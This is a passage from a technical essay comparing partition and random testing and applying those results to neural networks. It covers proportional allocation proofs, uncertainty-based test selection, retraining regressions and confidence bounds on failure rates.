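which is roughly h/L. With 20 subdomains and h = 0.001, each subdomain has to meet a limit of about 0.00005. To reach 90% confidence, the tester needs about 46,000 passing tests in each subdomain, or 920,000 altogether. For random testing over the whole domain, Hamlet and Taylor calculate 48,300. Partition testing thus needs about 19 times as many tests, although their published table gives a ratio of 38, twice what their formula yields.

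Partition testing does badly here because every subdomain must meet a much stricter limit than the whole. Hamlet and Taylor called it a "divide and founder" strategy. Partition testing needed fewer tests than random testing only when the tester accepted very low confidence.

They had doubts about this model themselves. To calculate the number of random tests, they counted a pass in one subdomain and a pass in another as different kinds of result. With a pass and a failure for each of 20 subdomains, that makes 40 kinds. But random testing ignores the subdomains, so this choice seems arbitrary. If all passes count as one kind, the number of tests falls from 48,300 to about 2,300.

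They also questioned whether tests can be independent samples of everything a program does. A tester chooses inputs, but some parts of a program run on almost every input while others hardly ever run. In 1985 Hamlet had compared this to using a magnet to draw from an urn of steel and brass balls. Only the steel ones come out, however many times the tester draws.

Hamlet had also described a case where partition testing is better. If failures are spread evenly over the subdomains, and random tests may neglect some subdomains, no number of random tests can give as much assurance as testing within each subdomain. The model is therefore weak evidence against dividing the inputs, especially when the tester knows that some important kinds of input are rare.

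### Why proportional allocation is never worse

Simulation results depend on the failure rates researchers choose. Elaine Weyuker and Bingchiang Jeng looked for results that hold whatever the failure rates are. In 1991 they proved that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to detect a failure if all subdomains are the same size and get the same number of tests. The two methods are equally likely to detect one if the failures are also divided equally among the subdomains. Weyuker and Jeng also showed that a poor division can make partition testing many times less effective than random testing.

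Few useful divisions have subdomains of equal size. Tsong Yueh Chen and Yuen Tak Yu therefore extended the result to subdomains of any size, provided the number of tests in each is proportional to its size. In *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing* (1995), Chan, Chen and colleagues considered this version more applicable to common methods such as path testing.

The proof is short. Let pi be the share of inputs that fall in subdomain i. The overall failure rate is the weighted average of the failure rates in the subdomains, so the overall pass rate is the weighted average of the pass rates:

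1 − θ = Σ pi(1 − θi).

A weighted arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean with the same weights. To calculate the geometric mean, one raises each number to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Therefore

1 − θ ≥ ∏(1 − θi)^pi.

Raising both sides to the power n gives

(1 − θ)^n ≥ ∏(1 − θi)^(n·pi).

Under proportional allocation, subdomain i gets ni = n·pi tests. The right-hand side is then the probability that partition testing finds no failure, and the left-hand side is the same probability for random testing. Partition testing is therefore at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, and the two are equally likely only if every subdomain has the same failure rate.

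Chen and colleagues call a partition testing strategy "universally safe" if it does at least as well as random testing for every program, wherever the failing inputs are. Proportional allocation is universally safe, and Chen and Yu later proved that no other allocation is.

Other allocations can do worse than random testing because giving one subdomain more than its share of the tests leaves another with less. Suppose that all the failures lie in the second subdomain and are rare even there. The probability of detecting a failure is then almost the same as the expected number of failures found. Random testing puts more tests into that subdomain on average, so it is more likely to find a failure. Equal allocation gives clear-day images a third of the tests instead of 90%, so it does badly when the classifier fails mainly on those images.

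### Using proportional allocation in practice

The shares are rarely whole numbers. With 50 tests, the road-sign classifier should get 45 clear-day images, 4.5 images in rain and half an image at night. Chen and colleagues describe a simple procedure for such cases. The tester gives every subdomain one test, then repeatedly gives the next test to the subdomain with the fewest tests relative to its size. The road-sign classifier then gets 44 clear-day images, 5 in rain and 1 at night. When few inputs fail, the procedure maximises the number of failures the tester can expect to find in the worst case. The strict guarantee against doing worse than random testing no longer holds, but any loss should be small.

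If a subdomain gets several tests, the tester can divide it further without lowering the detection probability. With 300 tests, this can continue until there are 300 subdomains of equal size with one test each. For the road-sign classifier, a tester could sort a large collection of recorded images by brightness, cut the list into 300 equal parts and pick one image at random from each, without having to decide what counts as night. Chen and colleagues report an experiment that applied such equal divisions to published programs with deliberately inserted errors. The improvement over random testing averaged about 7.5% and ranged from statistically insignificant to 27%.

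Equal division also spreads the tests out, which helps if failing inputs lie close together. A mistake in a condition such as "if x is greater than 10" often affects a whole range of neighbouring inputs. Adaptive random testing exploits this by generating several random candidates, running the one farthest from all the earlier tests, and repeating until a test fails. I. K. Mak tried it on 12 programs in 1997. In nine of them, it needed many fewer tests to find the first failure, up to 50% fewer. In the other three, the failing inputs were scattered and the improvement was not statistically significant.

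Ntafos, who had worked on the original simulations, criticised proportional allocation in 1998. He pointed out that exact proportions can require an enormous number of tests. A kind of image that makes up one-millionth of the input distribution gets a whole test only if there are a million tests. He also argued that proportional allocation makes partition testing, the stronger method, resemble random testing, which produces the same proportions on average. He found little difference between the two in his simulations, and increasing the number of tests from 100 to 4,000 raised the detection probability of proportional allocation only from 93% to 99.95%.

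Chen and colleagues replied that nobody had recommended running thousands of extra tests just to get exact proportions. Approximate proportions were good enough, and partition testing could still guarantee a test in every subdomain, which random testing cannot. They said the differences in Ntafos's simulations were small because both methods were already almost certain to find a failure. When one method succeeds more than 90% of the time, the other can beat it by less than 10 percentage points.

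They also denied ever calling proportional allocation the best method. They recommended it to testers who know nothing about where the failures are and want to avoid doing badly. In practice its advantage can be very small. For the road-sign classifier, 318 random tests would match 300 proportionally allocated ones, so Ntafos's objection about cost was reasonable.

### When nobody knows which category is worst

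Chen and Yu's guarantee covers the worst case, so it holds even if every failure lies where the tester has looked least. In 1999, Walter Gutjahr studied what happens on average when the failure rates are uncertain, treating them as independent random quantities with the same expected value. This describes a tester who has no reason to think one subdomain is worse than another but doesn't assume they are all the same. According to Chen and colleagues, he found that partition testing could then be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure, where k is the number of subdomains.

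To see how the factor k can arise, imagine ten kinds of image, one of which makes up almost all the images in use. Suppose that for each kind, independently, there is a 1% chance that the classifier fails on every image, and that otherwise it handles them all correctly. Ten random tests will almost certainly all be of the common kind, so they have about a 1% chance of finding a failure. One test of each kind finds a failure if the classifier fails on any of the ten kinds, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, nearly ten times as high.

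The advantage is smaller when failure rates differ less. Suppose one kind of road-sign image has a failure rate of 0.4% and the other two have 0.1%, but the tester doesn't know which kind has the higher rate. With 300 tests, equal allocation finds a failure with probability 0.45, whichever kind it is. Random testing does so with probability 0.67 if it is clear days, 0.32 if it is rain and 0.27 if it is night, an average of 0.42. Proportional allocation has the same average to two decimal places. So equal allocation is slightly better on average, though it does much worse than random testing when clear days have the higher rate.

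Gutjahr's result also qualifies Hamlet and Taylor's claim that homogeneity matters little. In the example with ten kinds of image, partition testing does well because each kind either always passes or always fails, and the kinds differ greatly in size. In Hamlet and Taylor's basic model, the subdomains differed less in size, and even the good ones contained some failures that random testing could find. Chen and colleagues take Gutjahr's work as support for partition testing when subdomains vary widely in size and the program treats the inputs within each one fairly uniformly.

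The choice therefore depends partly on how much risk the tester will accept. Equal allocation is a reasonable bet for a tester who is looking for bugs and thinks rare conditions are at least as likely to cause failures as common ones. A tester has good reason to think this if developers trained the classifier mostly on clear-day images. Proportional allocation suits a tester who has no such reason or who has to defend the choice to someone else.

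Other aims lead to other allocations. Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos considered failures with different costs in 1993. If testing reveals no failures, their best allocation makes the number of tests in each subdomain proportional to its share of use multiplied by the cost of a failure there. If a mistake at night costs ten times as much as one in rain or on a clear day, night images should get about 28 of the 300 tests instead of three. In 1994, Li and Malaiya recommended concentrating on common inputs even more than proportional allocation does when there are few tests, and spreading tests more evenly when there are enough to aim for very high reliability. The allocation that gives the most precise estimate of the failure rate also depends on how much results vary within each subdomain.

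### How much time a better test is worth

All these comparisons give both methods the same number of tests, but choosing tests systematically takes time that a random tester could use to run more tests. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculated how much time systematic testing can take before random testing becomes more efficient.

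Böhme and Paul's model is very favourable to systematic testing. It assumes that the systematic tester can divide the inputs into perfectly homogeneous subdomains and tests each once, in random order. The random tester knows nothing about the subdomains and often tests the same one twice. A random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units. Böhme and Paul measure progress by x, the share of the input domain that lies in subdomains with at least one test. They call x a degree of confidence, but it is unrelated to a confidence bound on the failure rate.

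The calculation is simplest for k subdomains of equal size. The systematic tester needs xk tests to cover a share x, which takes cxk units of time. After n random tests, the expected share covered is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n. For large k, this reaches x after about −k ln(1 − x) tests. Setting the two times equal gives the highest cost at which systematic testing keeps up:

c = −ln(1 − x)/x.

Systematic testing can cover 80% of the inputs as quickly as random testing if each systematic test takes at most about twice as long as a random one. The limit is 2.6 times for 90% coverage and 4.65 times for 99%. Random testing is faster at first because almost every test reaches a new subdomain. With 100 subdomains and systematic tests that take twice as long (c = 2), random testing has covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time, and systematic testing 40%. Their coverage is equal after 160 units, and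 systematic testing is ahead from then on because random tests mostly repeat subdomains already covered.

For subdomains of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an approximate upper limit of

c = 1/(ex − ex²),

where e is about 2.718 and x is at least 0.63. At 90% coverage this is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41, including the time spent analysing the program. In their experiments, systematic testing often had to be considerably faster than this limit to stay ahead. But when a few subdomains were huge and very many were tiny, it could afford to be much slower, because random tests rarely reach the tiny ones.

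They also proposed combining the methods. The tester starts with random tests and tracks how long it takes to reach each new subdomain. When the expected wait for the next one exceeds c, the tester switches to systematic testing. With equal subdomains and c = 2, the tester switches when random testing has covered half of them. On average, the combination covers any given number of subdomains at least as quickly as either method alone, if switching takes no time.

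For a learned system, the time per test includes the time a person spends labelling the input. If labelling a road-sign image takes a minute, a random test takes at least that long. By the formula for equal subdomains, a tester who wants to cover 90% of the inputs could then spend about another minute and a half choosing each image before random testing became faster. If an automated test of an ordinary program takes 10 milliseconds, the tester could spend only about 16 milliseconds choosing each input. But the calculation assumes homogeneous subdomains, which the night images are not, so the tester would have to label many more images than the calculation allows for.

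## Whether the results for programs hold for neural networks

The proof that proportional allocation is never worse than random testing uses only the size of each subdomain, its failure rate and the number of tests, so it holds for neural networks as well as for programs. It assumes that the subdomains don't overlap, that the tester draws inputs independently, that every test either passes or fails, and that the system doesn't change during testing. Tests of a neural network can meet all four conditions, but testers can easily break them by accident.

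### What the proof assumes

The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the subdomains' failure rates only if each input belongs to exactly one subdomain. Dividing inputs by categories such as weather and light meets this condition, but dividing them by a system's inner workings often doesn't. Hamlet and Taylor give the example of statement testing, which groups inputs that make a program execute the same statement. A single run executes many statements, so the groups overlap. Groups of images that activate the same unit of a neural network also overlap, because one image activates many units.

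Hamlet and Taylor's remedy is to make each distinct combination of groups its own subdomain. A network can quickly have too many combinations to test. LeNet-1, a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, has 52 units. If each is either on or off, there are 2^52 combinations, about 4.5 quadrillion, while the usual test set has 10,000 images.

Images taken from the same video clip may not be independent tests. Suppose a tester of the road-sign classifier takes 30 images from each of ten short clips, and the images in a clip always pass or fail together. The 300 images then amount to only ten independent tests. With a failure rate of 0.38%, the chance of finding a failure is about 4%, compared with 68% for 300 independent images.

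A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but some networks output a number. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* includes networks that predict the angle of a steering wheel, and no prediction will match the correct angle exactly. To count failures, a tester has to choose a tolerance, and a wider tolerance gives a lower failure rate for the same network.

Language models raise a different difficulty, because they often choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Let q(x) be the probability that one run on input x fails. The failure rate in subdomain i is then the average of q(x) over the inputs in it:

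θi = Σ P(x | i) · q(x),

where P(x | i) is the probability of x among the inputs of subdomain i. If every test draws a new input and runs it once, it fails with probability θi, and the formulas for detection probability hold unchanged.

The results for programs no longer hold if the tester runs the same input several times and counts each run as a separate test. Suppose that 1% of inputs always fail and the rest never do. Running 100 inputs once each has a 63% chance of finding a failure, but running ten inputs ten times each has only about a 10% chance. If every input fails on 1% of its runs, both plans have a 63% chance. A tester who doesn't know which case applies should prefer new inputs to repeated runs.

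The last condition is that the system stays fixed during testing. A classifier with frozen weights meets this condition, but a model that its provider updates partway through does not. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations also fails to meet it, because one test can affect the answer to the next.

### Whether failures gather in the same subdomains

The proof doesn't guarantee that dividing the inputs will help, because that depends on whether the division separates inputs that fail often from those that seldom fail.

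Any system with a fixed output for each input has a perfect division, which groups inputs that share both the system's output and the correct output. For a classifier that distinguishes 40 road signs, this gives 1,600 subdomains. The classifier is always right in 40 of them and always wrong in the other 1,560. Hamlet and Taylor describe such a division as "perfectly useless for testing", because a system is correct only if all the subdomains of wrong answers are empty, and sampling from the others can't show that. The tester can easily get a classifier's answers, but also needs the correct labels to complete the division, and the work of testing is in obtaining those labels.

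Testers of ordinary programs hope that inputs that take the same path through the code will pass or fail together. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that this doesn't hold for the corresponding divisions of a network's inputs, which use the values of the network's units to cut the input domain into a huge number of small cells. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples spread throughout the cells, while the available natural images were very sparse. A network that passes one test may therefore still fail on other inputs in the same cell, and testers will have no natural image for many cells.

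They also suspected that earlier studies had credited coverage with failures that were actually found by searching for adversarial examples. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that bears on both points. It started with 1,000 images of handwritten digits that two small networks classified correctly. Each image was varied at random 10,000 times, changing every pixel's value by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one variation changed the answer for 194 images on one network and 178 on the other, so random testing found no failure for about four-fifths of the images.

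Ma and colleagues then took 50 of the 734 images on which random variations had caused no failure in either network. They used a solver to find variations that switched chosen pairs of units on or off while changing the image as little as possible. Once the solver had worked through all the layers, about a tenth of its tests were adversarial examples. The comparison with random testing is unfair, because the researchers had already discarded every image on which random testing found a failure. The result also lends some support to the suspicion about earlier studies, since looking for the smallest change that switches a unit is close to looking for an adversarial example.

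The experiment shows that the surroundings of an image can contain failures that 10,000 random variations miss, so they are not strictly homogeneous. But the formulas for detection probability depend only on how often random inputs fail, and here they hardly ever do. Li and colleagues' objection is therefore serious for a tester who expects an attacker to search for failures, but much less so for one concerned with ordinary use.

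The two networks also tended to fail around the same images. Of the 266 images with a failure on at least one network, 106 had failures on both. If the networks' weaknesses had been unrelated, we would expect only about 35. The failures of one model can therefore help a tester decide where to test another.

Yan et al. (2020) later found that structural and non-structural measures complement each other and have some practical uses. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), a study of how to order tests for neural networks, notes that structural measures are widely used but have proved less effective.

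There is better evidence that a network's failures fall into groups with related causes. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, collected images that several networks had misclassified. They described each image by its correct label, the network's wrong answer, and features from VGG-16, a general image-recognition network. An algorithm then sorted the failures into 85 to 187 groups, depending on the network and the dataset.

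To check whether the groups meant anything, they took the ten largest groups for each of two networks. They added 85% of the images in one group to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this five times for each group. The table shows the average share of these test images that the retrained networks got right. The original networks had got all of them wrong.

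| Network | Held-back images from the same group | Images from other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 67% | 28% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |

Retraining helped far more within a group than outside it, so the images in a group probably fail for related reasons. The gains on other groups are harder to interpret. They may occur because correcting one fault partly corrects others, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest, but retraining a network for any reason will also correct some of its old mistakes by chance.

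A tester could not yet use these groups to divide the inputs. The researchers formed them from failures alone, using the correct labels, so nobody could have formed them before labelling the images. Images the network classified correctly may look like the failures in a group. A tester who divides unlabelled images by appearance will therefore usually get subdomains that contain both passes and failures. Under Hamlet and Taylor's analysis, this mixture is acceptable provided that a few subdomains fail much more often than the rest.

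### Common failures and expensive labels

Hamlet and Taylor thought a failure rate of 4% far too high for released software, but it is ordinary for a classifier. The networks that Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested failed on 12–17% of their test images.

When failures are common, they are easy to find, so the probability of detecting at least one hardly distinguishes one testing method from another. With a failure rate of 4%, 57 random tests have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of one in 10,000, the same chance requires about 23,000 tests.

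One alternative is to count the failures found. Random testing finds nθ failures on average. Proportional allocation finds Σ n·pi·θi, where pi is the share of inputs in subdomain i. This also equals nθ, so by this measure proportional allocation loses its advantage over random testing. Only a tester who gives extra tests to the subdomains with high failure rates can expect to find more failures.

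Testers can also count the different kinds of failure they find. For example, a classifier might fail on 4% of inputs, with one common kind of failure affecting 3% and ten rare kinds affecting 0.1% each. In 300 random tests, the tester can expect 12 failures, nine of them of the common kind. Each rare kind has a 26% chance of appearing (1 − 0.999^300), so on average the tester sees fewer than four of the 11 kinds. The old formula is still useful, but it applies to each kind of failure separately.

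Failures can be as hard to find in some classifiers as in ordinary programs. The road-sign classifier, for example, fails on only 0.1% of clear-day images, so a tester who concentrates on those images will rarely see a failure.

An old argument for random testing was that running extra tests takes little effort, while dividing the inputs takes a lot. That argument is also weaker when test inputs are hard to label. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* describes a hospital that wants to check a diagnostic network on its own patients. Scans provide plenty of images, but finding out whether one shows a malignant tumour may take a biopsy.

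Grouping the unlabelled images takes little time compared with labelling. The same study used the values in a network's last hidden layer to choose a representative sample. Choosing 100 images took about eight seconds for a small digit network on a laptop and seven minutes for a large photograph classifier on a server. If labelling an image takes a minute, the better choice makes up for those seven minutes once it saves seven labels. In the experiments, it typically cut the number of labels needed to estimate accuracy by about half.

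The old argument for random testing still applies when no one has to label the tests by hand. Ma and colleagues could run 10 million tests on each network because every altered digit kept the label of the original image. With so many tests available, there was little reason to choose them carefully. The argument also applies when a rule can check the output.

### Spreading the tests apart

Adaptive random testing runs the random candidate farthest from all the earlier tests. It works best when failing inputs lie close together, because the neighbours of a passing test will then probably pass too, so it makes sense to look elsewhere. In *Code Coverage of Adaptive Random Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2013) cite several observations that failing inputs often lie close together in ordinary programs. For example, Paul Ammann and John Knight found continuous regions of failing inputs in programs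 that decide whether to launch a missile, and Peter Bishop found them in programs that shut down nuclear reactors.

The tester usually generates ten candidates for each new test and measures how far each is from the tests already run. When the inputs are numbers, geometric distance works. For other inputs, Chen, Kuo and colleagues use the categories and choices of the category-partition method, and count the categories in which two inputs differ. A clean sign on a clear day and a clean sign on a foggy night differ in two categories, weather and light.

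In 2011, Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand criticised adaptive random testing for the time it takes to calculate all these distances. With ten candidates per test, choosing n tests requires about 5n² distances. Suppose a program fails on one input in 100,000, so that random testing needs 100,000 tests on average to find a failure. Even if adaptive random testing needed only half as many, it would have to calculate 12.5 billion distances. In that time, a computer could run a small program far more often than the 50,000 tests saved. Testers can reduce the work by comparing candidates only with the most recent tests. Chen, Kuo and colleagues report that this makes the method only slightly less effective.

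The criticism is much weaker when people label the outputs. Choosing 1,000 images requires calculating about five million distances, which a computer can do in seconds or minutes. Labelling those images at one a minute takes almost 17 hours. It is harder to find a measure of distance that is related to failure. Two photographs of the same sign can differ in nearly every pixel because one is brighter, and an adversarial example can be almost identical to an image that passes.

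Aghababaeyan and colleagues examined this by measuring distance between features instead of pixels. Their most successful measure was geometric diversity. Each image becomes a list of numbers, or vector, and the vectors of all the images in a test set S form the rows of a matrix V. The diversity of the set is

G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ),

where Vᵀ is V with rows and columns swapped and det is the determinant. The result is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 it equals sin²φ, where φ is the angle between them. Two images with identical features score 0, two at an angle of 60° score 0.75, and two at right angles score 1.

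They drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They calculated each set's diversity and counted how many of the groups of failures described earlier it contained. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the two, which compares rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For three small networks that classify digits or clothes and a larger one that classifies photographs, the correlations were between 0.25 and 0.39. More diverse test sets tended to reveal more kinds of failure, but diversity accounted for only about 6–15% of the variation in the ranking.

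The researchers also checked whether diverse sets of images contained more kinds of failure simply because they contained more kinds of image. They grouped the whole test set, including the images that the networks got right, and found that sets covering more of these groups did not contain significantly more kinds of failure.

In preliminary experiments, the diversity of a test set had no significant relationship with the share of images that a network got wrong. A tester who only wants many failures would therefore gain little from a more diverse test set, but diversity looks modestly useful for finding different kinds of failure. The study compared more and less diverse random samples. It did not build a test set for maximum diversity, so we can't tell from it how many fewer labels a tester would need with one.

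The networks were also rather weak. The LeNet-5 network in this study classified 88% of its handwritten digits correctly, while another LeNet-5 network reached 98.7% in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*. The failures of a more accurate network may fall into different groups.

### Testing where the model is unsure

Hamlet and Taylor's suspicion testing focuses on routines that the least experienced programmer wrote, that have failed before, that did not pass an inspection, that changed late in the project, or that a designer is uneasy about. A tester who would normally run N random tests to exercise every branch of a routine might run 5N on a suspicious one.

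A similar list for a classifier might include kinds of image that were scarce in the training data, signs that two people labelled differently, and conditions in which an earlier version did badly. Unlike ordinary programs, a classifier also gives every possible answer a confidence score, so a tester can look for likely errors by labelling the images whose scores indicate the most uncertainty.

DeepGini, which Yang Feng and colleagues published in 2020, is a well-known way to measure this doubt. If the classifier gives the possible answers the probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the score is

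1 − Σ pj².

The score is 0 when one answer gets all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more answers. Another common measure, the margin, is the difference in probability between the two most likely answers, and a smaller margin means more doubt. The table applies both measures to three invented images.

| Image | Stop | Yield | No entry | DeepGini | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
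| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

A tester with one label to spend would choose image C by DeepGini and image B by margin. Neither would choose A.

When failures are rare, labelling the images a classifier is least sure about can find many more failures than labelling images at random. Suppose that a classifier gets 38 of 10,000 unlabelled road-sign images wrong. Labelling 300 at random finds about one of the 38. If 30 of the 38 are among the 300 images the classifier is least sure about, labelling those 300 finds all 30. The classifier is confidently wrong on the other eight, and the tester may have to label many more images to find them.

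When failures are common, no method can find many more of them than random selection does. Each test can reveal at most one failure, so a method can find at most 1/θ times as many failures as random selection, where θ is the failure rate. This limit is 263 for the road-sign classifier, but only 1.7 for the least accurate code model that Asgari and colleagues tested, which got 58% of its inputs wrong.

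Recent studies mostly support selection by doubt as a way of finding failures. Asgari and colleagues found it effective for revealing failures early. *MetaSel* (2025), which studied models trained further for a new task, also found measures based on the model's probabilities effective. Some newer methods that refine these measures by checking how the model handles similar labelled images did slightly better in certain cases but were comparable overall. The study's own selection method did better in every comparison, though this needs independent confirmation.

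Random selection can do better when the confidence scores are misleading. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* reports an experiment on digit networks trained with the labels of two digits, such as 0 and 8, swapped. The networks got about a fifth of the images wrong, and using their confidence to choose a sample gave much worse estimates of accuracy than choosing at random. A network that has learned to label every 8 as a 0 will tend to do so with high confidence, so a search that starts with the least confident predictions would probably reach these mistakes last.

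A change in the kind of input can cause the same problem, because the scores may be unreliable on images unlike those in the training data. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) describes a method that deals with this by using DeepGini for familiar inputs and random selection for unfamiliar ones. The tester must then be able to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

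Selecting the inputs with the lowest confidence can also produce many near-copies of the same failure. If the classifier has low confidence on signs at night, most of the 300 images may be dark ones, and the tester will learn little about other conditions. The DATIS method therefore removes redundant inputs after ranking them. A simpler remedy is to divide the images by weather and light, then choose those with the lowest confidence in each category. This combines confidence-based selection with partition testing. It still covers conditions in which the classifier gives wrong answers with high confidence, although it is likely to miss the images that get those answers.

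### What retraining does to old test results

When programmers repair an ordinary program, they usually change a few lines. If an input doesn't run those lines or anything that depends on them, the program gives the same output as before, so an earlier passing result for that input is still valid. Repairs sometimes break other things, so careful teams rerun their old tests, but they can use the structure of the code to see where a repair might have broken something.

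Developers usually repair a network by training it further on the inputs it got wrong. This changes weights that the network uses for every input. If x is the input that failed, one small step of training changes the output f for another input z by approximately

Δf(z) ≈ −η · ∇f(z) · ∇L(x),

where η is the size of the step, L(x) is the error on x, and ∇ denotes the list of slopes with respect to all the weights. The output for z stays the same only if the product of the two lists of slopes happens to be zero. Otherwise it moves, and it can move in the wrong direction.

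A classifier with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it scores an image by adding 2 × redness and 1 × brightness, both measured relative to an average image, and labels it a stop sign if the score is above zero. All three images below show stop signs. The classifier misses the one taken at night, so a developer adds 0.2 times that image's redness and brightness to their respective weights, which become 2.2 and 0.4.

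| Image | Redness | Brightness | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign at night | 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Sign in glaring sun | −1 | 4 | 2 | −0.6 |
| Fresh sign on a clear day | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The classifier now recognises the sign at night but misses the one in glaring sun, which it got right before. To fix the night image, the developer had to make brightness count for less, and the correct result for the sunny image depended on brightness. The third image's score doesn't change, because multiplying its values by the corresponding values of the night image and adding the products gives zero.

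A real network has many more weights and can often fit all three images at once, especially if the developers also retrain it on the original training data, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did to avoid losing accuracy. Even so, retraining on one group of failures changed the answers for more than a quarter of the images in other groups. Those changes were improvements, but the comparison included only images that the network had previously got wrong, so it could not reveal new mistakes on images it had got right.

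Overall accuracy can hide such mistakes as well. Suppose a classifier fails on 38 of 10,000 labelled images before retraining and on 30 afterwards. Retraining may have corrected eight failures and introduced none, or corrected all 38 and introduced 30 new ones. A tester can tell which by comparing the results image by image. This takes only computing time, because the labels are still valid.

The images used for retraining are an exception. The classifier has now seen their correct answers, so passing them shows little about similar images. This is why Aghababaeyan and colleagues held back 15% of each group. A tester who sends every failure to the developers has none left to check the repair with, and has to find and label new ones. Hamlet and Taylor made a related point about ordinary programs, where a test that exposed a fault has no further significance once the fault is gone.

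## Estimating the failure rate from labelled tests

Once developers stop changing a system, somebody has to decide whether it is reliable enough to use. The tester then labels a fresh set of inputs, uses them to estimate the failure rate θ, and works out how far off the estimate could be. The possible error matters most when the tests go well. Ten passing tests and ten thousand passing tests both give an estimated failure rate of zero, but ten thousand justify much more trust.

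### When every test passes

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the usage distribution and the system passes every test. If the true failure rate is θ, this happens with probability (1 − θ)^n. A high failure rate would make so many passes unlikely, so the tester can rule it out. For 95% confidence, the tester rules out every rate at which n passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. With α standing for that 5%, the highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − θ)^n = α, so

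θ ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

After 300 passing tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound after n passing tests is close to 3/n, which gives 1% for 300 tests. For 99% confidence, the bound is close to 4.6/n.

The road-sign classifier fails on 0.38% of the images in use, so it has about a 32% chance of passing 300 random tests in a row. A tester who saw that result could correctly report a failure rate of at most 0.99%, but not a rate of zero.

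The 95% means that if many testers each draw a random sample and calculate a bound, the true failure rate θ will be at or below the bound for at least 95% of them. This is not the probability that θ lies below one particular bound, though Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people commonly confuse the two. To get a probability for θ, the tester has to assume how likely each failure rate was before the tests. If every rate was equally likely, the 95% bound after 300 passes is again 0.99%, but other assumptions give other bounds.

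Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very large number of tests. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that a tester needs about 4.6 million passing inputs from real use to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs. They contrasted this with a typical partition test, which tries one input in each of 100 subdomains. Treated as a random sample, 100 passing tests give high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25 (the formula gives 1 in 22 at exactly 99% confidence). Hamlet and Taylor argued that no choice of subdomains can make up for such a difference. If a person takes a minute to label each image, 4.6 million labels would take nearly 40 years of full-time work.

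### When some tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the tester looks for the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ C(n, j) · θ^j · (1 − θ)^(n−j) = α,

where the sum runs over j from 0 to k, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n. The solution is the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. With k = 0 it is the same as the bound for a clean result. A computer solves the equation easily for other values.

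| Failures in 300 tests | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 2.56% |

These are one-sided bounds, which only limit how high the rate can be. Statistical software often gives a two-sided interval, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After 300 passing tests, the upper end of that interval is 1.22%.

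Many evaluations use a simpler interval, the observed rate θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few failures. If no test fails, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point zero, even though the true failure rate may be higher.

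Bowyer and colleagues measured the problem on 80,000 simulated test sets of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over simulated systems with accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval does much worse for a system that rarely fails. For the road-sign classifier and 300 random images, it contains the true failure rate only about 68% of the time, because every sample without a failure gives an interval that contains only zero.

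Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that gives 0 to 1.26% after 300 passing tests. They consider the exact interval too wide on average, but for a safety claim, a slightly pessimistic bound does less harm than an optimistic one. Small benchmarks need one of these methods. If a model answers all 20 questions in a benchmark correctly, the exact one-sided upper bound on its failure rate is still 13.9%.

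### A claim for every category

Users may want to know that a system is reliable on every kind of input, including rare ones. Suppose a tester divides the inputs into 20 categories, runs 300 tests in each, and all 6,000 pass. Considered alone, each category has a 95% upper bound of 0.99% on its failure rate. But each bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

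To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds at once, the tester needs a confidence of 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.74%, in each. That leaves α = 0.0026, and the bound for each category rises to 1 − 0.0026^(1/300), or about 2.0%.

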